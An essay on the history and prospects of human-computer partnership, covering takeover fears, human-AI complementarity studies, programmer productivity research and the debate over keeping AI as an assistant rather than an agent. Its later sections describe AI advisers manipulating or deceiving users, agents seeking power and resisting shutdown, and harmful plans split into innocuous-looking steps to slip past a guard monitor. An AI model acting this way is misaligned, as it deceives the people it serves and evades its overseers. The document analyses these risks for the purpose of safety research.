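Computers also threatened jobs less than people had expected. Yood cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed large computers. The companies laid off nine of the 2,800 employees affected, or about 0.3 percent. Yood considers that figure a little misleading, because some companies moved workers to other departments or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. Ensmenger agrees that computers caused no large-scale job losses in this period outside a few occupations, and he finds more resistance to computers among managers than among clerks.

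American businesses had about 5,400 computers in 1960 and more than 74,000 by 1970, according to Ensmenger, and many owners were unhappy with them. In 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey claimed that computer projects were in trouble in all but a few exceptional companies. *Fortune*, which had once predicted that office robots would "eliminate the human element", published "Computers Can't Solve Everything" in 1969. Two years later a *New York Times* reporter quoted by Martin judged that the computer had been less useful than its supporters supposed and much less harmful than its detractors claimed. By then newspapers had replaced their story about giant brains with one about waste and disappointment, and neither story involved symbiosis.

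Artificial intelligence research also had disappointments. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government that was so critical of the field that public funding in Britain nearly disappeared. Marvin Minsky had said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation, but according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he admitted in 1982 that it was one of the hardest in science.

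Nobody seems to have measured how much these failures calmed the public. They would explain a decline in fear more simply than the cooperative vision does, because it is hard to imagine being ruled by a machine that cannot translate a newspaper. If this explanation is right, the fear should return whenever machines improve.

### The fear in the surveys, the laboratories and the cinema

Martin lists surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991, all of which found that a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. These people agreed, for example, that there was no limit to what computers could do, or that computers were "strange and frightening". The 1991 survey is the most relevant because the Macintosh had been on sale for seven years by then. But Martin gives no percentages, and the surveys did not all question the same kind of people, so her summary doesn't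 show whether the share was slowly falling. Some people who were in awe of computers may also have admired them.

Worries about jobs and control also persisted. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), more than a third of respondents felt computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they destroyed more jobs than they created. Morrison's Australian respondents were worried about unemployment and the control computers could have over their lives. He suspected that people had become more anxious about computers during the 1970s, although he was comparing two different countries.

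The people building the machines had not dismissed the idea of a machine takeover. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They were roughly divided between calling the risk negligible and calling it substantial, and far fewer called it overwhelming. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, but little is known about how the pollsters chose the 67.

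In June 1972 ten men from the field, including Michie, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. They put off any action until machines were more capable. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting published in 2023, calls their claim that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. If that is right, some of the quiet about takeover in the 1970s came from researchers who, much like IBM's salesmen before them, had reasons not to raise the subject.

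In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, an interactive program that ran on MIT's time-sharing system and imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's sentences into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists proposed developing it to treat patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should never give certain decisions to computers, even if computers could make them, because those decisions require wisdom and compassion.

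Weizenbaum feared that people would hand power to machines, rather than that machines would seize it. *Good Data Going Bad*, a 1984 column written after he debated Michie on television, summarises his case that systems were already growing beyond human comprehension and that human values played no part in what the machines decided. His view complicates the claim that the cooperative vision displaced fears of takeover, because the danger he saw came from the close, conversational use of computers that Licklider had hoped for. People trusted a machine more readily when they could talk to it easily.

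Film-makers continued to portray the older fear of machines turning on people. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), released eight months before Engelbart's demonstration, a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer takes control of the world. *WarGames* (1983) combined this fear with personal computing, as its teenage hero uses his home computer to reach a military machine that nearly starts a nuclear war. Films are weak evidence of belief, since people also enjoy ghost stories without believing in ghosts, but these films show that the idea was still familiar enough to draw audiences.

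### Two fields competing for money

The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin explains the changing fortunes of the two ideals differently. He worked in both artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) argues that the two fields competed for money and talent, so HCI grew when AI declined and struggled when AI was in favour.

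| Period | Artificial intelligence | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | A short lull after early promises | Sutherland gets access to the TX-2 and builds Sketchpad |
| Mid-1960s to mid-1970s | Generous funding, bold forecasts | Slow progress |
| Mid-1970s to early 1980s | Funding cuts in Britain and the US | New laboratories, and a professional society in 1982 |
| 1980s | A new boom after Japan's Fifth Generation project | Competes with AI for funding and attention |
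| 1990s | A second long decline | Computer science departments hire HCI staff |

If Grudin is right, the displacement claim reverses cause and effect. The cooperative approach gained money and students when the dream of autonomous machines failed, and had to compete for them again when that dream revived. His account fits the academic field better than it fits the inventions. Engelbart's demonstration and the Alto both date from years when, by his account, HCI was progressing slowly, and the Macintosh succeeded during an AI boom.

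Some people lost their fear of a machine takeover because they had begun to hope for one. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that a few months after reaching genius level its powers would be incalculable. Another researcher, Ross Quillian, said that if people and such machines ever came into conflict, his loyalties would go to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. Grudin, then a student, remembers finding the article reassuring, because the world had nearly had a nuclear war in 1962, its leaders seemed powerless, and intelligent machines offered hope of a way out.

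John Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) is about this rivalry. He contrasts John McCarthy's artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, which set out to simulate human abilities, with Engelbart's nearby, which set out to extend them. In his view, engineers still choose whether to design people into their systems or out of them. This describes the two aims well, but many of the people involved did not take sides. Licklider funded both laboratories, Engelbart planned to borrow from AI, and Markoff himself describes how Terry Winograd, who made his name with a program that understood English, later turned to HCI. Money spent on one laboratory was not available to the other, but a person could believe, as Licklider did, that the computers of the day made good tools and that later ones might take over.

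### How much of the claim survives

The claim that the cooperative vision displaced fears of machine takeover does not hold for the public. The fear was still there in 1991, and any decline is better explained by causes that began earlier, mainly the small number of layoffs and the poor performance of the machines. IBM's publicity probably also reduced it, although nobody has measured its effect or the vision's. Testing the claim would require asking the same people the same question before and after they started using a computer, and no one appears to have done so.

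The cooperative vision more plausibly had a limited effect on fears of takeover. The people who designed interactive computers, and by the 1980s many of their customers, came to think of a computer as a machine on a desk that does nothing until its owner uses it. This made the question of takeover easy to ignore without answering it.

The personal computer was a better answer to another fear, that governments and corporations would use computers against everyone else, as Pam Hart's group in San Francisco had warned. Apple used that fear to introduce the Macintosh in January 1984, with a television advertisement in which an athlete throws a hammer at a giant screen showing a human dictator. In *The Terminator*, released that October, the threat is instead an American defence computer that decides to exterminate mankind.

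## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

Licklider and Engelbart compared a person who has a computer with a person who does not. Machines can now do many tasks by themselves, so a partnership also has to beat the machine working alone. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. Complementarity becomes harder to achieve as the machine improves.

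### The cases where they disagree

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 90 percent of cases and a person in 80 percent, and that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in 2. Only the machine is right in 18, and only the person is right in 8. The pair's gain or loss therefore depends on how they settle the 26 cases in which exactly one of them is right.

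To beat the machine, the pair has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of those 26 cases (69 percent). Someone who always sided with the machine would get exactly 18 right, so the person has to recognise some of the machine's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. This gets harder if the machine improves and the person stays at 80 percent.

| Machine's accuracy | Cases in which exactly one is right | Share of these the pair must exceed | Most the person can add |
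|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 16 points |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 8 points |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 4 points |
| 99% | 21% | 96% | 0.8 points |

If a machine is right in 99 percent of cases, a person is right in 80 percent, and their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 cases there are 8 where only the person is right and 198 where only the machine is. If she correctly overrules the machine in 6 of the 8 but wrongly overrules it in 6 of the 198, the two together are no more accurate than the machine alone, even though she has reviewed all 1,000 cases.

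A partnership can thus still help after the machine has overtaken the person, because the person may catch errors the machine makes. It stops helping when those errors become so rare that looking for them does more harm than good. This agrees with Licklider's forecast that symbiosis would be temporary, but it does not predict when symbiosis will end, because that depends on how well people spot the machine's mistakes as well as on how many it makes.

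In practice, the errors of people and machines are seldom independent. A machine that has learned from people's decisions may repeat their mistakes, and if the person also got all ten of the machine's wrong cases wrong, she could add nothing. A partnership works best when the two have different information and so make different mistakes, as with the dispatcher who hears about a closed bridge over the radio.

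### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of partnerships between people and machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess, in which each player could consult the program Fritz 5. They drew 3–3. The match could not show whether a person with a program beats a program alone, because both players had the same help.

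"Freestyle" tournaments, which let entrants combine people and computers as they liked, came closer to a test. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first in a series of eight held from 2005 to 2008. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes an essay in which Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and also a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One event is weak support for such a broad conclusion. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, a team running Hydra, a program with its own multiprocessor hardware, won the next tournament, holding off a German "centaur" (a human-computer team) in the last round.

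*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* makes a broader comparison, between 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. It evaluates their moves using Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. The teams had 85 of the top 100 results for how often they played the move Stockfish would have chosen, but they did slightly worse than the programs on the average size of their errors. Even in the years when the teams were most successful, their advantage therefore depended on the measure used.

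By 2013 some observers found it hard to see any major advantage left in pairing a person with a chess program. In a 2017 freestyle tournament a program playing alone came first, and the best centaur, a team of human and program, came third. The Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person in these teams seldom added his own chess judgment, and instead usually decided which program to follow when several gave conflicting advice. This is the choice in the 26 cases of the calculation. Once the programs became strong enough, it stopped mattering who made that choice. It mattered again when some new programs worked on quite different principles, but by then another program was making the choice.

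In chess, people working with machines continued to do better than machines alone for perhaps ten to fifteen years after a machine beat the best human player. Other fields may not follow the same timetable. Everything relevant to a chess game is on the board, so the player never has information that the machine lacks, as a driver might after hearing on the radio that a bridge is closed.

### Experiments with people, AI and both

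*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

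Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

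One experiment used the same interface, and an AI with the same 73 percent accuracy, for two tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points lower than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

These figures fit the calculation. If the errors were independent, the people judging reviews chose correctly in about 60 percent of the cases where exactly one party was right, and they needed 69 percent to match the AI alone. The people classifying birds chose correctly in about 86 percent of such cases and needed only 61 percent to match their own score working alone. At the same 86 percent, they would score about one point higher than the machine alone if paired with a 95 percent accurate machine, and nearly two points lower if paired with a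 99 percent accurate one. The rate would probably change with a better machine, whose remaining mistakes might be harder to recognise. Image software has improved a great deal since these experiments, so the bird result is a poor guide to what a partnership would achieve now.

The kind of task mattered too. Combinations scored 0.27 below the better party alone on tasks where people chose among fixed options, and 0.19 above it on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work contains routine parts that a machine can fill in around a person's idea. In most of the decision experiments, both parties made the whole decision and the person then chose between the answers. Only three of the experiments divided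 the task between people and AI in advance, as the engineers who studied function allocation would have done, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly affect whether the combination beat the better party.

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only experiments with generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 included 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52 for the loss. Generative models therefore have not removed the loss, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show whether it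 has grown.

The second figure is less certain than you might expect from the number of papers, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work. They also required peer review, which takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, but the researchers do not claim that dividing it caused the improvement. People gained most from AI on tasks where it outperformed them, and on those tasks a partnership has the most trouble beating the AI alone.

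Both analyses leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, such as the problems that Licklider thought people could not even formulate without a computer. These tasks have no solo score to compare with the combined result.

### Programmers from 2025 to 2026

Studies of programmers cover real work and follow the tools as they improve. They show whether programmers do better with AI than without it. Complementarity is harder to achieve because the pair must also do better than AI alone, which these studies do not measure.

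*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. People who misjudge AI's help this much may also misjudge when to rely on it.

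METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, started another in August 2025, as developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The 19 percent slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025 and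 is no longer a good estimate for programmers in general.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The developers mainly used Cursor and then Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released during the study.

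Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for company-wide changes in each month, and estimated an increase of 46 percent at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. The company placed no limits on spending, and its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026.

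The gain was about 44 percent in codebases started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The developers in METR's first trial worked on mature projects, so better models may have offset the slowdown without removing all the difficulty of old code.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

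*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, using data from 2022 to 2026. It measured commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work unattended. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

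Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula, if both inputs count equally and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI's output increases what a stage produces by about 21 percent, and even unlimited AI output increases it by only 26 percent. The estimate reflects what the tools could do up to early 2026, and would change if AI took over more of the later stages.

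### Performance, understanding and control

A company could respond to this bottleneck by hiring reviewers or by dropping human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster work and people who want humans to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has taken the first side and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

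The evidence on performance does not clearly count against StrongDM. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on a much smaller share of the changes, but developers did not have to undo a larger share. The share of changes undone can miss defects that surface later, and it does not measure whether anyone still understands the code. A team's results can stay steady for some time while its members understand less and less of what they approve.

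Accuracy scores have the same limitation. A person who approves every answer from the machine that is right 90 percent of the time scores 90 percent. So does a person who works through each case herself and makes the right choice in 18 of the 26 disagreements. Only the second is likely to notice if the machine gets worse. She also keeps her skill. If her own accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, she would have to choose correctly in more than 79 percent of disagreements, instead of 69 percent, to do better than the machine.

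People may therefore have reason to stay in charge even when it lowers performance. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a combination with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's aims do not match human values. In the hotel review experiment, leaving the final decision to a person lowered accuracy by four points. Few websites would accept that loss to keep a person in charge of filtering reviews, but many people would accept a larger one to keep an officer in charge of committing weapons, as SAGE did.

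## Can AI be kept an assistant and not become an agent?

An air force that wants an officer to decide when to commit weapons has to know which machines would leave that decision to the officer. The usual distinction is between assistants, which answer or propose and leave the decision and the action to a person, and agents, which take the actions themselves. Since 2012 researchers have argued about whether people can keep AI as an assistant, and whether doing so would make them any safer.

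### Displaying an action or carrying it out

The argument began with a review of a charity, the Singularity Institute, which hoped to design a superintelligent machine whose goals would be in harmony with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool and which is now called an assistant in this debate.

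Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first, which is the same for both, the program uses its data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. In the second, a tool displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked as a tool, and he expected advanced AI to do the same, because programmers who can separate the two steps can always write a version that only displays the action.

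The separation can also be undone, since anyone with a program that displays its best action can connect it to something that performs the action. With a language model, this takes a short loop that runs whatever the model proposes, feeds back the result and asks for the next step. Karnofsky's argument therefore gives good reason to think powerful assistants are possible, but little reason to think they will remain assistants.

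Karnofsky's definition also has trouble with advice that nobody reads. If ambulance dispatchers relay a computer's recommendations without reading them, the computer is choosing the crews. But the program still only displays recommendations, so by his definition it is a tool.

A better definition counts an AI system as an assistant in a particular use if the people who receive its advice would act differently when the advice is bad. The ambulance service could test this by inserting 50 wrong recommendations into a simulated month of calls. If the dispatchers stop 45 of them, they are making the decisions, but if they stop only two, the computer is. The same program could therefore be an assistant in one city and in effect an agent in another.

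### How advice can go wrong

Karnofsky considered a tool safer because misleading its user would not raise its score. He was much more worried about an agent with carefully designed goals. Even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the design, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, because nobody could test the agent before switching it on, whereas people can test a tool's suggestions one at a time.

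Karnofsky had heard three objections to building AI as a tool. The first was that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The second was that a tool might need to act in order to collect data. He thought it could work with the data it had and explain what else it would like people to collect. The third was that some team would build an agent anyway to outrun its rivals. He answered that a team that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. If he is right, having a safe tool does not protect people from an agent launched by someone else.

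Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that the instruction to display a plan in a user-friendly way hides most of the difficulty, because a programmer has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. Suppose the program favours explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs and lead to a cheap solution, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to end his disease. The program predicts that if it tells him he will certainly die soon, he will kill himself, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the statement true. If the program favours good outcomes instead, it may tell him something false that leads him to do what it scored as best.

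Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers that matter most. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell from reading it whether the protein will fold as predicted. He disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software too, since cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds without human approval. He argued that programs are built to require approval mainly where it takes little effort and is useful.

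The patient example assumes a program that chooses its words by predicting how the reader will react. Google Maps does not do this, since it draws a route the same way for every user. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the form of the explanation in advance, though a fixed form may explain very little of a complicated plan. Yudkowsky's worry applies much better to a chat assistant, which writes its explanations freely and has learned partly from what people approved of.

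### Why people might choose agents anyway

Four years later the essayist Gwern Branwen argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that even safe assistants would lose to agents. One of his reasons was that the faster a machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Suppose a computer needs 90 seconds to choose an ambulance crew and the dispatcher needs ten to approve the choice. Leaving her out saves a tenth of the time. If a better computer chooses in one second, leaving her out saves more than nine-tenths. Branwen added that people would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions from a map.

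He also expected people to check a system less as they came to trust it, and he mentioned drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. Navigation raises another problem for the idea that a human check is enough. When thousands of drivers use the same app and each takes the route that looks quickest, together they can slow traffic across a whole district. A driver who checked his own route carefully would not notice this, because no single recommendation is wrong.

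Branwen's other reason was that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material cracks, to within one part in a thousand of the possible range. If it can choose each test, it needs only ten, because it can always test the middle of the remaining range. If it is given results from tests at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen concluded that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer, and will often beat it. He allowed that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

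Most of the choices he listed, however, are made inside the computer or during training. A program may choose which part of a picture to examine, which examples to study or how long to calculate. AlphaGo played its games against itself in a simulation. A developer can give a system all of this freedom while it learns and then let it only advise once people use it. The system would still lack knowledge that comes only from acting in the real world, such as how an unfamiliar customer will respond to an offer. Training may also have side effects. Branwen had considered it mostly theoretical that a system trained only to predict might act like an agent, until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text, could play the part of one.

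His argument about cost has held up better. Once agents wrote much of programmers' code, reviewing and releasing it became the bottleneck, which fits his prediction that pressure builds on whichever step still needs a person. The bottleneck does not show that removing the person produces better software.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with Branwen about what people would want to buy. He argued that people value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. He expected developers to provide these as separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. A translation service, for example, might need deep knowledge of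 history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler therefore saw no compelling reason to build a single machine that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals.

Drexler did not object to agents as such. He thought the danger begins when a machine's goal has no limits, whereas Karnofsky thought it begins when the machine acts. Karnofsky would have called a system that books flights within a budget an agent because it takes actions, but Drexler would have counted it as a service because its task has an end.

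Drexler also proposed a way to remove a computer's incentive to give manipulative advice. Suppose a plan would save a company £100,000, and the manager has a 50 percent chance of accepting it if the computer describes it honestly but a 90 percent chance if the computer plays down the risks. A computer trained to maximise actual savings will play down the risks, because that saves £90,000 on average instead of £50,000. Drexler suggested training it to maximise the savings that would follow if the manager accepted the plan. That figure is £100,000 either way, so the computer gains nothing by deceiving the manager.

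This removes a motive for deception, but it does not give the manager a reason to think. If he accepts everything, the chance of acceptance is 100 percent whatever the computer tells him, so the two ways of training it have the same result. The computer is then choosing the company's plans. Drexler himself noted that the line between an adviser and an agent can blur, because advice affects the world through the people who take it. He also warned that when developers compete for users, advice that people like will often beat advice that is good for them.

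He thought senior people would nevertheless keep the important decisions. The need for speed pushes missile defence and financial trading toward automatic control, but long-term strategy has higher stakes and leaves time to deliberate. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also offer a list of excellent options, from which even a hurried leader could quickly pick one.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted this approach in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while a combination of weaker ones would find it harder to compete with a unified agent. He did not see how even the writing of his own essay could be split up, because he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. Complicated projects would also need something to coordinate the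 services, and this coordinator would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

Ngo also questioned whether leaders would keep their role. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, shareholders have no reason to pay her, and they may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Ngo in turn thought that a system of services was much less likely than a unified agent to cause a catastrophe.

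Since then, a single language model has become able to translate, write essays and program. This supports Ngo's doubts about splitting intelligence into specialised parts. It weakens the rest of Drexler's case less, because people can still give a general model a limited task and budget. But users then have to keep choosing to limit its tasks, and Drexler wrote that people would probably build a superintelligent agent unless others actively prevented it.

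### Who gains from replacing people

These arguments assume that a company replaces people when machines do the work better or more cheaply. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that companies have reasons to automate even when society would gain more from augmentation. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. When machines imitate people closely enough to replace them, workers lose the power to bargain for a share of what the machines produce. Workers keep that power when machines help them do new things, because they remain indispensable.

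Brynjolfsson imagined that the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their time. They would have had pottery and tunics without effort, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things people could not do before. He also noted that the American tax system favours equipment over labour. If a worker would do a job for $100 and the tax on employing him is $25, a firm will replace him with an untaxed machine that costs $115, although the machine uses more resources.

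In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made proposals that would reduce this bias. They wanted the government to tax the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment and algorithms at equal rates, fund research on tools that make workers more useful, and build up enough expertise to judge such tools. Equal taxes would protect the job of the worker in the example, since a firm would no longer pay $115 for what he does for $100, but they wouldn't protect it if a machine cost $60. Where a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, as in many of the experiments on joint decisions, an employer also has a reason to automate that doesn't come from taxes.

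Brynjolfsson's argument is about who gets the money and the power. Sharing income generously in an economy full of agents would address part of his concern, but Karnofsky's worry about machines that nobody can test in advance would remain.

### An AI that explains instead of acting

By 2025 the leading AI companies were working on general-purpose agents, and some researchers had stopped expecting assistants to prevail by default. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed deliberately building a different kind of system. Bengio and colleagues start from the premise that nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals that rule out unwanted behaviour. Ashby's economic machine could have met its three targets in ways nobody wanted, and a more capable agent would find more of them. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one in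 every test but departs from it later. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running and gains power. Because the harm could be extreme and nobody can say how likely it is, Bengio and colleagues think developers should take precautions now.

Their alternative, called Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Developers would train it to explain what people write and do, whereas they train current language models to imitate it. Someone who doubts an answer could ask for the reasons behind every step. Bengio and colleagues want it to help human scientists, to help researchers build more capable AI safely, and to guard against agents. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the estimate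 exceeded a limit set by people.

They also try to prevent the system from steering the world through its predictions. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election may help that candidate win. They therefore suggest asking the AI to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. This removes a possible incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts, but it makes some forecasts less useful. A navigation service that predicted traffic as though no driver had seen its predictions would send users to an empty side street without accounting for the traffic they would cause there.

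A guard system that limits the risk of each action can still allow a large total risk. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and a thousand agents each take a thousand actions a day. The agents could then cause up to one serious harm a day on average, even if every risk estimate were exact. An agent could also spread a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless. The guard might therefore have to estimate the risk of a whole course of action, which is much harder.

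People would also have little part in individual decisions. They would set the limit, and the guard would then allow or block actions by itself. This resembles the veto power Ashby gave his machine, though Bengio's system would use it to prevent actions, not to search for a solution. By the test with the wrong recommendations, the agent and its guard together form an automated system. This system may well be safer than the agent alone, but the added safety would come from the guard's accuracy.

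In 2025 Scientist AI was a research plan, presented without equations. Bengio and colleagues argue that its training has a single best solution, so more computation should bring the system closer to it, whereas current systems seem to become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. This remains a prediction until someone builds a large version. Branwen's economic argument is also a challenge for the plan, because a company that wants its accounts done will not buy an explanation of them instead. Scientist AI therefore seems more likely to work alongside agents than to replace them, a possibility the plan includes.

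### A ban on full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, accept AI agents but argue for limiting how much control people give them. They reviewed research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and concluded that the more control users give up, the greater the risk to people. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They also recommend that developers avoid agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because such agents could override the people in charge of them.

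Errors are one reason for the rising risk. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 90 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 37 percent chance of completing 100. A person who checks the work every ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. The other main reason is that more people can misuse a system that acts. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which an outsider tricks an agent into sending them confidential information. An assistant that can't send anything can still be tricked into giving bad advice, but somebody has to act on that advice before the information leaves.

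A rising risk does not by itself justify a ban, since the benefits may rise too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this for some of the values they consider. An agent that needs less guidance can do more for its user, such as helping a blind person navigate a busy staircase. But their review lists the benefits and risks without measuring them, so a regulator cannot use it to determine when the risks outweigh the benefits.

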